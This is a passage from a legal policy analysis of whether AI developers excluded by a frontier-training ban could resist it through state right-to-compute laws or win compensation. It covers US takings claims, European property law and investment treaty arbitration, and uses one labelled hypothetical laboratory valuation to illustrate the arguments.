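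The Act limits Montana's legislature less than its language suggests. A legislature generally cannot bind later ones with an ordinary statute, so a later state cap on compute would normally override the Act. To avoid this, the Act declares that Montana's constitution already contains the right, but judges make the final decision on what the constitution means. The Act also doesn't specify who can sue or what compensation they might receive.

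### The model bill and its progress

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a non-profit that drafts bills for state lawmakers, promotes a *Right to Compute Act* almost identical to Montana's. It uses Montana's test and list of compelling interests but leaves out the duty to write a risk management policy. Four of its clauses refer to "sections 1 through 7", which matches the numbering of Montana's Act but not its own, so ALEC probably copied Montana. In March 2026, ALEC included the bill among seven proposals in a guide for state lawmakers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026).

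Other states have been slower to act:

| State | Measure | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212 | Became law in April 2025 |
| Arizona | HB 2342, which only stops local governments restricting computing at home | Became law in 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Defeated in the House |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124 | Passed the House in March 2026; the Senate sent it for further study in May |
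| Ohio | HB 392 | A House committee approved an amended version in June 2026 |
| South Carolina | H. 4657 | Went to a House committee in January 2026 |
| Idaho | A similar bill | Failed in committee |

New Hampshire's bill had looked likely to pass. The New Hampshire General Court's *relative to the right to compute* (2026) records a 15–0 vote in the House committee, followed by a 5–0 vote in the Senate committee to send it for study. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) reports 96 submissions against the bill and 11 in favour. People who submit testimony aren't representative of the public, but senators would have seen from these numbers that the bill was unpopular with those who cared most.

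The *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would suit AI developers better than Montana's law in one respect, because it expressly protects developing and deploying computing systems as well as using them. But the bill binds only state agencies and local governments and exempts the legislature, so Ohio could pass it and later enact a compute cap without contradicting it. New Hampshire's failed constitutional amendment would have been much harder for legislators to override.

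### Objections and replies

Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* say these laws are presented as protecting individuals but could mainly help large companies, by making it harder for states and towns to regulate AI projects. Montana lets officials act against nuisances such as noise, but a town worried that a data centre would raise electricity bills might struggle to show that this counts as a nuisance.

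In *Right to Compute Explained*, Barkley and Chinault reply that the laws protect phones, home servers and business software as well as large AI models, and that fraud and other crimes remain illegal. They would rather regulate harmful conduct than computing capacity. They cite SB 1047 as a threat because, although its threshold targeted only the largest developers, it could have made lower thresholds easier to impose. They warn that compute thresholds could make it illegal for universities and start-ups to train advanced models without government approval.

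That warning describes a joint project fairly well. But a rule that waits for harmful conduct is least useful when a single mistake could be catastrophic, which is why supporters of a joint project want to control training. Adam Thierer, quoted in Palmetto Promise's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*, says a right to compute makes innovators "innocent until proven guilty". That principle appeals to people who think the likely harms are small enough to correct afterwards.

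Some critics say existing property and speech rights make an explicit right to compute unnecessary. Barkley and Chinault answer that an explicit right gives courts and agencies a clearer starting point. They are probably right about state restrictions, because it is uncertain how far the First Amendment protects training.

### Federal bans and state resistance

No state right-to-compute law could protect a firm from a valid federal ban, because under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal statutes and treaties override conflicting state laws. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court rejected Missouri's attempt to stop federal officers from enforcing a law that carried out a treaty on migratory birds. Some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, so a firm might gain time if Congress delayed.

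Montana's Act and the ALEC bill both state that they do not displace federal law. They also protect computing only for "lawful purposes". If Congress made large training runs illegal, a developer could hardly claim that its run was lawful.

States can, however, refuse to help, because the Supreme Court's anti-commandeering cases bar Congress from giving orders to state governments. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court held that Congress could not make states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress wished or take ownership of it. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to local officials, whom Congress had told to run background checks on gun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court held that Congress could not forbid states to legalise sports betting.

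A state could therefore forbid its police and regulators from looking for illegal training runs or sharing electricity records that might reveal them. Montana's Act doesn't do this directly. A firm could use the Act to challenge a state rule or permit condition that helped enforce the federal ban. But a judge might find that the firm's purpose was no longer lawful, so an explicit non-cooperation law would work better.

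Such a law could not declare the federal ban invalid. In 2024, a federal appeals court struck down a 2021 Missouri law that declared certain federal firearms rules invalid in the state and penalised local agencies that helped enforce them. Congress could also offer states money, within limits, to cooperate, and could apply the ban to state universities on the same terms as private companies.

States that refused to cooperate would probably hinder a joint project less than they hindered federal marijuana policy. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress could ban even home-grown marijuana that a state allowed, but federal agents could not visit every user without state help. Frontier training needs enormous data centres, which a small team of federal inspectors could monitor on their own. State resistance would matter more if better methods let people train dangerous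 models on ordinary equipment.

The joint project might even benefit from right-to-compute laws. If it hired a private laboratory, the laboratory could use Montana's Act to challenge a county that tried to block its data centre.

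## Takings claims: must the state compensate a firm barred from training?

A firm that could not overturn the ban might still seek compensation from the government. The Fifth Amendment says the government may not take private property for public use "without just compensation". The government would almost certainly have to pay for a laboratory's chips if it seized them, but it would probably owe nothing if it only ordered the laboratory to stop training, even if the company lost most of its value.

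### Money, with the ban still in force

The Tucker Act lets owners sue the federal government for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, and they have six years to do so. The court can award money, but it generally cannot cancel the law or order that caused the loss.

Other courts will rarely halt a taking either. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) concerned a Pennsylvania landowner whose township made her open a small family graveyard to the public. The Court held that owners can sue as soon as a government takes their property without paying. It added that if owners can get compensation afterwards, governments "need not fear that courts will enjoin their activities". A firm that won a takings case against a joint project would therefore get a payment, possibly years later, but still be unable to train, a result that may suit its shareholders better than its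 researchers.

A firm that thinks the ban is unlawful should ordinarily ask a court to block it, as the steel companies did in 1952. But a federal statute generally prevents the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a firm's case while the firm already has a lawsuit over the same facts pending in another court. So a firm that spent years contesting the ban's legality could run short of time to claim compensation.

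### Seizing or destroying property

Courts are strictest about physical seizure. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal programme to support raisin prices required growers to hand over part of their crop. The Supreme Court called this a taking and held that the Constitution protects movable goods as well as land from seizure. An order to hand over chips would be much like this.

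*Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) extended the rule to people entering private land. California had given union organisers access to farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the Court held that this was a taking even though the farmers kept their land. It made an exception for many health and safety inspections. That exception would probably cover inspectors looking for illegal training runs in a data centre, but it would not cover government engineers who used the owner's chips for the joint project.

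Shares are property too, and the law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that taking half of the companies' stock would plainly require compensation, even if Sanders calls it a tax. He thinks it would be harder to challenge a government that used subsidies or regulatory pressure to get shares, as the Trump administration did with Intel.

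The law is less settled on orders to destroy property, as shown by the litigation over bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. After a gunman used one in a mass shooting at a concert, the government classified them as illegal machine guns and told owners to destroy them or hand them in. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, refused to compensate the owners. The court reasoned that machine-gun law already limited their property rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021). Fed Circuit Blog reports that one judge preferred a different reason, the government's "police power" to protect public safety.

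The Supreme Court later struck down the bump-stock rule because the agency had no authority to make it. That revived another case, which involves 85,000 bump stocks and the patents of a manufacturer, Slide Fire, according to inversecondemnation's *CFC Govt Ordering Destruction of Bump Stocks Could Be a Physical Taking* (2026). The government argued it had not seized anything because the owners had destroyed the devices themselves. In May 2025 the Court of Federal Claims rejected that argument. The judge relied on *Horne* and held that a legal demand backed by penalties was enough, inversecondemnation explains. In June 2026 the court also let Slide Fire pursue claims for its patents and for the cost of destroying its stock. These rulings only let the case continue, and the owners have not yet won any money.

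An order to delete model weights would resemble the bump-stock rule. The government could not easily reuse the Federal Circuit's reasoning, because no federal law comparable to the machine-gun ban limits who may own weights. It would have to argue that the danger alone excuses it from paying. After the revived case, firms also have some hope of claiming compensation for property they lost under an order that a court later cancels. The Administrative Procedure Act would not provide that compensation.

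### Model weights as trade secrets

A laboratory's most valuable property may be information. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that often only trade secret law protects it. Copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical process produces a model's weights. Patents cover few of the improvements in data and technique that make models better.

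The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. To sell a product, pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their research data, which the agency used when considering rivals' applications. The Court held that this use could be a taking if a company had submitted the data while the law promised to keep it confidential. Without such a promise, the company had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

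A joint project could try to use this distinction by requiring firms to disclose their methods in return for a licence, without promising to keep those methods secret. Musser suggests that regulators do something similar, but notes that some scholars think the government cannot make a company give up property to get a licence. *Horne* also helps the firm. The government had compared selling raisins to selling pesticides in *Monsanto*, but the Court replied that raisins are not dangerous and that permission to sell them is not a special government benefit. A judge would have to decide which of the two products a frontier model more closely resembles.

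Publishing a trade secret destroys it. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients. The state had offered no compensation, which helps explain why the court blocked the law instead of only awarding money. A federal disclosure law would be harder to block because companies could seek compensation under the Tucker Act.

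Firms also have to say exactly what the government would take. In xAI's case against California's training-data law, the judge accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "generalized, abstract" claim. A laboratory could easily identify a file of weights but would find it harder to identify what its researchers know, and it could hardly claim compensation for researchers who left to work for the joint project.

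### Losing every profitable use

A regulation can be a taking even when the government seizes nothing. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a developer paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and the state then banned him from building houses on them. The Supreme Court held that a state must compensate a landowner if its rules remove all economically beneficial use of the land, unless property or nuisance law already prohibited the banned use.

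A training ban would rarely go that far. The owner could still rent its chips and data centres to other companies or use them to run existing models. It could also keep selling access to models it had already trained, and use its secret methods to train smaller ones. In *Lucas*, the Court also warned owners that new rules might make their movable goods worthless, so chips and weights may have less protection than land.

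The firm might argue that it had completely lost one valuable thing, the right to do frontier training. Courts usually reject this way of dividing up property. In *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the city used a landmarks law to stop the owner of Grand Central Terminal from building an office tower above it. The owner argued the city had taken all of its airspace, but the Supreme Court considered the whole site, which still worked as a railway station.

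### The gold mines and Prohibition

The closest precedent for a training ban is a wartime order against gold mining. In 1942 the United States was short of copper and copper miners. The War Production Board told all but the smallest gold mines to stop breaking new ore within seven days and to end all operations except maintenance within 60. The Board hoped the miners would move to copper mines. The order stayed in force until June 30, 1945.

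Six mining companies won in the Court of Claims, a forerunner of today's Court of Federal Claims, and the government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million. The Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). Justice Harold Burton, writing for the majority, stressed that the government had never occupied the mines, used their equipment or wanted the gold. It only wanted scarce labour and machinery to go where the war effort needed them. Burton called temporary economic restrictions "insignificant" compared with the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation.

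Fewer gold miners had moved to copper mines than hoped, but Burton thought it was enough that officials had decided carefully and for a proper purpose. A court could therefore uphold a training ban without proof that it had made anyone safer.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, said this was the only order of the Second World War that shut down a lawful, productive industry. He thought the result was the same as if officials had taken possession of the mines, because the companies had lost all use of them and the government had got everything it wanted. The government did take possession of a coal mine in 1943 to avert a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951) the Court made the government cover some of the mine's operating losses. Under these two rulings, mine owners could get compensation if the government ran their mine,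 but not if the government ordered it to close.

An excluded firm could point out that the gold order was temporary, that it came during a world war, and that the government did not start mining gold itself. A joint project might ban private frontier training permanently, in peacetime, while doing such training itself. These differences are real, but the government could cite other precedents.

The Prohibition cases show that a permanent peacetime ban does not always require compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a state ban on brewing had cut the value of a brewery from $10,000 to no more than $2,500. The Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate the owner for a ban meant to protect the public. In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), it upheld a national wartime ban on liquor sales. That law gave owners seven months and nine days to sell their stock and let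 them export it afterwards, according to the opinion on FindLaw. In *Jacob Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920), the Court upheld a ban on weak beer that had taken effect immediately. A wind-down period would therefore help the government's case, but it may not be essential.

The government has also won a takings case after it took over an industry's work. Congress made airport screening a federal responsibility after the September 11 attacks. Huntleigh USA, a private screening company, had contracts with about 75 airlines and lost that business. In *Huntleigh USA Corporation v. United States* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the government had taken over the company's functions but not its contracts. The law regulated the airlines, so Huntleigh's losses were only an indirect result.

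A laboratory would have a better claim than Huntleigh because a training ban would apply to it directly. But a chip seller or data-centre landlord that lost business when laboratories stopped training would be in much the same position as Huntleigh. In Huntleigh's case, the Federal Circuit relied on *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), in which a customer with a contract to buy steel cheaply got no compensation after the government requisitioned the steel company's entire output. If the government requisitioned Nvidia's chips for a joint project, it would have to pay Nvidia, but probably not the laboratories that had ordered them.

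### A company that loses 60% of its value

When a regulation leaves the owner some profitable use of the property, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central*: how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action caused the loss. The example below uses invented figures to show how these factors might apply to a laboratory.

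| Part of the company | Before the ban | After the ban | If the government also takes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | $8 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Weights of existing models | $20 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| Customers and reputation | $12 billion | $12 billion | $0 to $12 billion |
| Expected profits from future frontier models | $60 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $100 billion | $40 billion | $8 billion to $20 billion |

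The ban costs the company 60% of its market value. But the cluster is just as valuable for running models as it was for training them, and the company can still sell access to its existing models. The whole loss is in future profits. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), where traders could keep their eagle-feather artefacts but not sell them, the Supreme Court called lost future profits "a slender reed" for a takings claim. The brewery in *Mugler* lost a larger share of its value and received no compensation.

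The company's expectations would depend on when it invested. If it bought the cluster before anyone in government seriously considered a ban, it could argue that it relied on the law as it stood. The government would reply that people had been proposing compute limits since 2023 and that AI companies had themselves warned about the dangers of their products. A company that kept buying chips while Congress debated the ban would have a weaker claim.

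The company's best argument rests on the kind of action the government took. Kansas closed breweries to stop people from drinking beer, whereas a joint project would continue frontier training and might sell the results. The company could argue that Congress had transferred its market to a competitor. The government would answer that one supervised developer is safer than several unsupervised ones. If judges accepted that answer, they would probably treat the ban as a safety rule.

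The company would therefore probably lose, though *Penn Central* cases are hard to predict. *TakeTok*, a comment in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, applies the same test to the TikTok ban and concludes that the government need not compensate the owners of banned foreign web services. An American laboratory would be a more sympathetic plaintiff than a Chinese-owned company, but it would still have to overcome the older cases.

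The result changes if the government also orders the company to hand over its weights and delete its copies. The company could argue that this was an outright seizure, so the court would not need to weigh the three factors. It would claim the $20 billion, and probably some of the $12 billion too, because its customers were paying for access to those models. It would still get nothing for the $60 billion in expected profits.

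The government might try to pay less by copying the weights and letting the company keep using them. *Monsanto* would support the company's claim, because much of a secret's value comes from keeping it from competitors. Compensation would then depend on how much value the weights lost once the project had a copy. A joint project could avoid this dispute by banning training but leaving existing weights alone, or by negotiating a price for them.

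### How much the government would owe

Owners who win usually receive the market value of their property on the day the government took it, plus interest. In the invented example, 5% simple interest would add $4 billion to the $20 billion if payment came four years later. Courts base compensation on the owner's loss, not the government's gain, so if the weights saved the joint project two years of work, the company could not demand the value of those two years.

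Laboratories rarely sell the weights of their best models outright, so appraisers would have few sales to compare. They could instead estimate the cost of training a similar model or the income from selling access. The two sides would also argue over whether to value the weights as if the ban existed. Newer models would probably make the weights obsolete within months without a ban, but under a ban the weights could stay valuable for years because competitors could not train replacements. Courts generally ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, which would favour the lower figure, the one that assumes no ban.

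A firm may also struggle to win compensation for lost customers and reputation. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court required the government to compensate a laundry's owner for customers lost while the Army temporarily ran the business during the Second World War. The Federal Circuit noted in Huntleigh's case that courts had allowed such claims for temporary takings but not for permanent ones. An owner who permanently loses a building can usually reopen elsewhere, but one waiting to get it back may be unable to. A laboratory could reply that it would have nowhere to reopen under a ban on frontier training.

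Congress could also create a special tribunal to value what the project took. The law at issue in *Monsanto* required pesticide companies to go to arbitration first, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A tribunal with technical experts might value model weights better than a judge could, but companies would worry about who chose the experts.

### Europe's more flexible rule

Governments in a joint project might owe less for property they seize in Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights protects possessions but does not always require a state to pay full market value for them. The leading case is *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986), which arose from the 1977 nationalisation of aircraft and shipbuilding companies.

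Parliament based compensation on what the companies' shares would have been worth during the six months ending on February 28, 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. This excluded any fall in value caused by fear of nationalisation, but it also made no allowance for later growth or more than three years of high inflation. Several former owners complained that they had received far too little.

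The European Court of Human Rights rejected their property claims. It said that a state must normally pay an amount reasonably related to a property's value, but may pay less than the market price when pursuing goals such as economic reform, and that judges would accept the legislature's choice unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". An American court would have started from the companies' value in 1977. The value of AI companies can change enormously in three years, so the choice of date could matter more than any other part of the formula.

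A European training ban that seized nothing would probably count as control of the use of property, which does not always require compensation. When Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid for surrendered guns but not for lost business. The European Court rejected a firearms distributor's complaint in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000), holding that future income becomes a possession only once a company has earned it or has an enforceable right to it. A European laboratory would therefore struggle to recover expected profits, as an American one would.

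Under *Lithgow*, foreign owners may be in a stronger position than British ones. The Convention refers to the general principles of international law on compensation, which the Court held protect only foreigners. A government that nationalised a laboratory might therefore have to pay its foreign shareholders more than its own citizens, even without a claim under an investment treaty.

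## Investment treaty claims by foreign investors

The *Lithgow* ruling on British shipbuilders suggested that governments may owe foreign shareholders more than local ones. An investment treaty can also let foreign shareholders claim damages from a government before private arbitrators, even if the country's own courts would award nothing. Some foreign shareholders in an American laboratory could use a treaty against the United States, although the laboratory itself could not.

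### How a claim works

To bring a claim, a foreign investor needs a treaty in force between its home country and the country that imposed the ban. The treaty must allow arbitration and cover what the investor owns. Most treaties cover shares, and many also cover loans, licences and intellectual property. Some 2,600 investment treaties are in force, according to *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026), a guide for AI investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Most connect only two countries, so shareholders in the same laboratory can have very different rights if they come from different countries.

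The investor must then show that the government broke a promise in the treaty. Governments promise not to expropriate investments without compensation. A ban can count as indirect expropriation if it destroys nearly all of an investment's value, even though the investor still owns it. Governments also promise fair and equitable treatment, which rules out arbitrary conduct and, under some treaties, protects expectations that the government created. An investor whose investment has lost only part of its value will usually have a better chance with a claim of unfair treatment than with one of expropriation.

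Specific government commitments support an investor's claim better than general encouragement does. After Spain cut its guaranteed prices for renewable energy, investors brought more than 50 claims. Quinn Emanuel reports that investors with a commitment about a particular plant did better than those who had relied on the general law. An AI laboratory's shareholders would therefore want to base a claim on a permit or signed agreement rather than a minister's speech praising AI.

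Three arbitrators usually hear the case, often under the rules of ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. They can order a government to pay, but they don't normally order it to repeal a law. The losing side can ask a separate ICSID committee to annul the award for serious faults, such as an improperly formed tribunal, but not simply because the arbitrators misread the law.

If an ICSID award stands, courts in every member country must enforce it like a final judgment of their own, although the investor can generally seize only property that the government uses commercially. An ICSID study cited by Quinn Emanuel found that governments paid or settled in about 90% of the cases whose outcome was known. Spain is an exception, with 15 unpaid awards worth at least $1.3 billion.

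### The right to regulate

A government's main defence is that it may protect the public without compensating everyone who loses money as a result. *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) is the best-known example. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet and limited each brand to a single variety. Philip Morris claimed under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay that Uruguay had expropriated its trademarks and treated it unfairly.

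The tribunal rejected every claim, with one arbitrator dissenting in part, and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs. It held that a proportionate health rule, made in good faith and applied without discrimination, is not an expropriation. Uruguay did not have to prove how much each measure alone had reduced smoking.

A government could defend a training ban in the same way, but it would have less evidence, because experts disagree about how dangerous frontier models will be, whereas nobody seriously disputed that smoking kills. Uruguay also did not sell the banned cigarettes itself, but a joint project might hire a domestic laboratory to continue frontier training. A foreign investor in a rival laboratory could then complain of favouritism.

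Temporary bans carry a different risk. In *Windstream v. Canada*, Ontario signed a contract with Windstream, then imposed a moratorium on offshore wind farms, saying it needed more scientific research. The tribunal found that the province had done little of the research and had left the company's position unresolved, and awarded Windstream C$25.2 million. A government that paused private frontier training ahead of a joint project and then did nothing to advance the project could face a similar claim.

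### The Devas cases and essential security

Some treaties also contain a security exception, and the Devas cases show how much depends on its wording. In 2005 Devas, an Indian company with foreign shareholders, agreed to lease capacity on two satellites from the commercial arm of India's space agency. India cancelled the deal in 2011, saying it needed the radio spectrum for its armed forces and other public purposes. Shareholders from Mauritius and Germany brought separate claims.

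The Mauritius treaty protected any action "directed to" essential security. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal held that this protection covered the 60% of the spectrum that it linked to military needs, but that India had expropriated the other 40%. The tribunal later awarded the shareholders $111 million plus interest.

The German treaty was stricter and excused only measures "necessary" for essential security. Deutsche Telekom, which held about a fifth of Devas, persuaded another tribunal that India had not met that test, and won $93 million plus interest. India has resisted paying and says Devas obtained its contract by fraud.

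A joint project that sold access to its models would also serve several purposes, so investors could argue that its monopoly protected its income as well as public safety. A tribunal that followed the Mauritius ruling might make the government pay for part of the investors' loss. However, a training ban is harder to divide than radio spectrum, because the government would say that only stopping all private frontier training could remove the danger.

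### Bans on nuclear power and oil drilling

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations by 2022, months after extending their operating lives. Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company with shares in two of the stations, brought a claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments in dozens of countries. UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a United Nations list of cases, records the amount claimed as €4.7 billion, while Quinn Emanuel puts it at €4.3 billion.

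The case ended before the tribunal ruled on whether Germany had broken the treaty. In March 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.43 billion, and Vattenfall dropped its claim. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million.

Quinn Emanuel presents the settlement as proof that the threat of arbitration can produce compensation. The threat probably helped, but the other three companies in the settlement were German and had no treaty claim against their own government. Germany's Constitutional Court had also already ruled twice that the law did not compensate the power companies properly. A treaty claim alone might therefore not win excluded firms a settlement of this size.

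Italy banned drilling near its coast and refused Rockhopper, a British oil company, permission to develop an oil field in the Adriatic. In August 2022 a tribunal ruled that this was an unlawful expropriation and awarded the company €190 million plus interest, according to Climate Case Chart. The tribunal based most of the award on what the field was expected to earn, a loss that American takings law rarely covers.

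An ICSID committee annulled the whole award on June 2, 2025, because one arbitrator had not disclosed a past criminal case against him in Italy. The committee did not decide whether Italy had been entitled to ban drilling. IISD's *Rockhopper Launches New ICSID Arbitration After Award Annulment* (2026) reports that Rockhopper collected €31 million from an insurance policy against annulment and filed a new claim. A new tribunal was in place by April 2026, according to IISD's *New Tribunal Constituted for Rockhopper v. Italy Resubmission* (2026).

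Italy had already left the Energy Charter Treaty when it refused the permit, but this did not protect it, because the treaty covers existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves.

### Huawei v. Sweden

The closest technology case, Huawei's ICSID claim against Sweden, is still undecided. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei equipment from new 5G networks and gave operators until 2025 to remove what they already had. A Swedish appeals court upheld the ban in June 2022 (Mukherjee, 2022, *Swedish court upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G gear*). By then Huawei had begun the ICSID case under a 1982 treaty between China and Sweden.

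Huawei is claiming 5.2 billion kronor (about $569 million) from Sweden for unfair treatment, discrimination and indirect expropriation. Sweden asked the tribunal to rule on some of its objections first, but the tribunal refused in 2023 because they overlapped with the main dispute. ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024) records a hearing in London that ended on December 5, 2024, and sets a timetable for final filings until June 2025. UNCTAD still listed the case as pending at the end of August 2026.

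The 1982 treaty has no security exception, so Sweden has to rely on its general right to regulate. The ruling could show how much evidence a government needs when it acts on a forecast of harm, as it would if it banned private frontier training. But Sweden singled out a Chinese supplier, while a joint project would also exclude domestic firms, which would make it harder for a foreign shareholder to prove discrimination.

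National courts have disagreed about compensation in similar disputes. In June 2026, a Danish court ordered the state to pay the telecoms company TDC NET about $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment (Xu 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). In Britain, the government forced the investment company LetterOne to sell a broadband business on security grounds. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that a court found no right to compensation at fair value. An investment treaty is most useful to foreign investors in countries whose own law gives them little right to compensation.

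### Which AI investors have a treaty

Many of the largest shareholders in American laboratories are American. Google held about 14% of Anthropic in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and Amazon perhaps a little more. Neither could bring a treaty claim against the United States.

Foreign investors also own large stakes. SoftBank, a Japanese company, expected to own about 13% of OpenAI after investing $64.6 billion (SoftBank, *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). GIC, a Singaporean state fund, helped lead Anthropic's May 2026 funding round, which also included the Singaporean state investor Temasek, MGX of Abu Dhabi, Brookfield of Canada and Baillie Gifford of Britain (GIC, 2026).

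The table shows which of these and other foreign investors could bring a treaty claim against the country where they invested. The CPTPP is a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain.

| Investor | Investment | Usable treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| GIC and Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic, United States | Yes, the 2003 US–Singapore free trade agreement |
| SoftBank (Japan) | OpenAI, United States | No |
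| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | Anthropic and OpenAI, United States | No |
| Brookfield (Canada) | Anthropic, United States | No |
| Baillie Gifford (Britain) | Anthropic, United States | No |
| Alphabet (United States) | Google DeepMind, Britain | No |
| Andreessen Horowitz (United States) | Mistral, France | No |
| ASML (Netherlands) | Mistral, France | No, because EU law bars such claims between members |
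| MGX (United Arab Emirates) | Planned AI campus with Mistral, France | Yes, a 1991 treaty |
| Nvidia (United States) | Cohere, Canada | No |
| Fujitsu (Japan) | Cohere, Canada | Yes, CPTPP |

Singapore's state funds are therefore much better protected than SoftBank, although SoftBank has invested far more in a single lab. A Norwegian pension fund with shares in American AI companies would also have no treaty to claim under.

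Treaty protection can also change quickly. A treaty between Canada and the United Arab Emirates came into force in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Developments in Canadian Investment Treaty Practice* (2026), so an Emirati fund investing in a Canadian laboratory could now be protected. European investors are still waiting for protection under the EU's trade agreement with Canada, because its investment chapter is not in force.

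### Moving shares to gain protection

An investor not covered by a treaty might transfer its shares to a subsidiary in a country that has one. SoftBank, for example, could try to hold its OpenAI shares through Singapore. Tribunals accept such transfers if the investor makes them early enough.

Philip Morris restructured too late to gain treaty protection against Australia's plain packaging rules for cigarettes. The government announced the rules in April 2010. In February 2011 the company moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary, and it later brought a claim under Australia's treaty with Hong Kong. In *Philip Morris Asia v. Australia* (2015), the tribunal refused to hear the case. It found that the company had restructured mainly to bring a claim over a dispute it could already foresee, and called this an abuse of rights.

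Philip Morris lost even though it moved its shares before Australia's parliament passed the law, so AI investors could not safely wait for Congress to vote before moving theirs. They would probably have to act by the time a government firmly announced a joint project, and perhaps sooner, because a detailed public proposal might already make a dispute foreseeable. The subsidiary may also need real business in its new home, because many treaties let governments refuse protection to a shell company that outsiders own.

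The first treaty claim against Britain may show how far an older treaty protects such structures. In 2025, Woodhouse, a Singaporean company, brought the claim under a 1975 treaty between Britain and Singapore after an English court cancelled permission for a coal mine in Cumbria. Legal Metals & Minerals News' *WCM vs UK* reports that a Cayman Islands fund owns Woodhouse. The claim was still pending in July 2026.

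Investors can sometimes use better terms from another treaty instead of moving. Many treaties contain a most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles investors to treatment as good as the host country gives investors from any other country. In June 2026 the Swedish Supreme Court held that one such clause let an investor use the arbitration rules of a different treaty (*An arbitral tribunal has been deemed competent*, 2026). Canada's treaty with the United Arab Emirates expressly rules this out.

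### Why the United States is less exposed

The United States has investment agreements with more than 50 countries, but not with most of the rich countries whose investors own large stakes in its AI labs. Its 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico narrowed investors' right to arbitration (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)*, 2022) and removed it between the United States and Canada. By the end of 2024, no foreign investor had won damages from the United States in a treaty case.

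Even GIC and Temasek would face a serious obstacle, because the US–Singapore agreement lets each government take measures "that it considers necessary" for its essential security. India had to persuade arbitrators that its security measures qualified, but the United States would argue that its own judgement settles the matter, or that arbitrators may check only whether it acted in good faith.

In *Seda v. Colombia* (2024), a tribunal dismissed American investors' claims because of a similar exception in the US–Colombia agreement. That agreement was more explicit that arbitrators must accept a government's use of the exception, so the ruling would help the United States but not guarantee a win.

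Britain and France have many older treaties that make broader promises to investors, often with no security exception. Canada falls between these two countries and the United States. CPTPP, which Canada has joined, has a security exception like the American one, and under it a government does not break the promise of fair treatment merely by disappointing an investor's expectations. But the United States has more frontier laboratories than these three countries, so most of the foreign money at risk is there, where investors would find it hardest to sue.

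### Example: a Singaporean fund with a 5% stake

Suppose a Singaporean fund owns 5% of the hypothetical American laboratory in the takings example. A training ban cuts the laboratory's value from $100 billion to $40 billion, so the fund's stake falls from $5 billion to $2 billion. The fund bought its shares years before anyone in government proposed a ban, and it has real offices and staff in Singapore.

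The fund would qualify as an investor and its shares as an investment. But it would struggle to prove expropriation, because it would still have its shares, its votes and 40% of its money. It could claim unfair treatment if the government had made the laboratory a specific promise, or discrimination if the government treated a comparable American-owned investment better. Discrimination would be hard to show, since the laboratory's American shareholders would also lose 60%.

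The United States could also object that the ban harmed the laboratory, not the fund. American treaties generally let shareholders claim on a company's behalf only if they own or control it. Tribunals have often let minority shareholders claim for the lost value of their own shares, but the United States disputes their right to do so. It would then invoke the security exception, and the fund would probably recover nothing.

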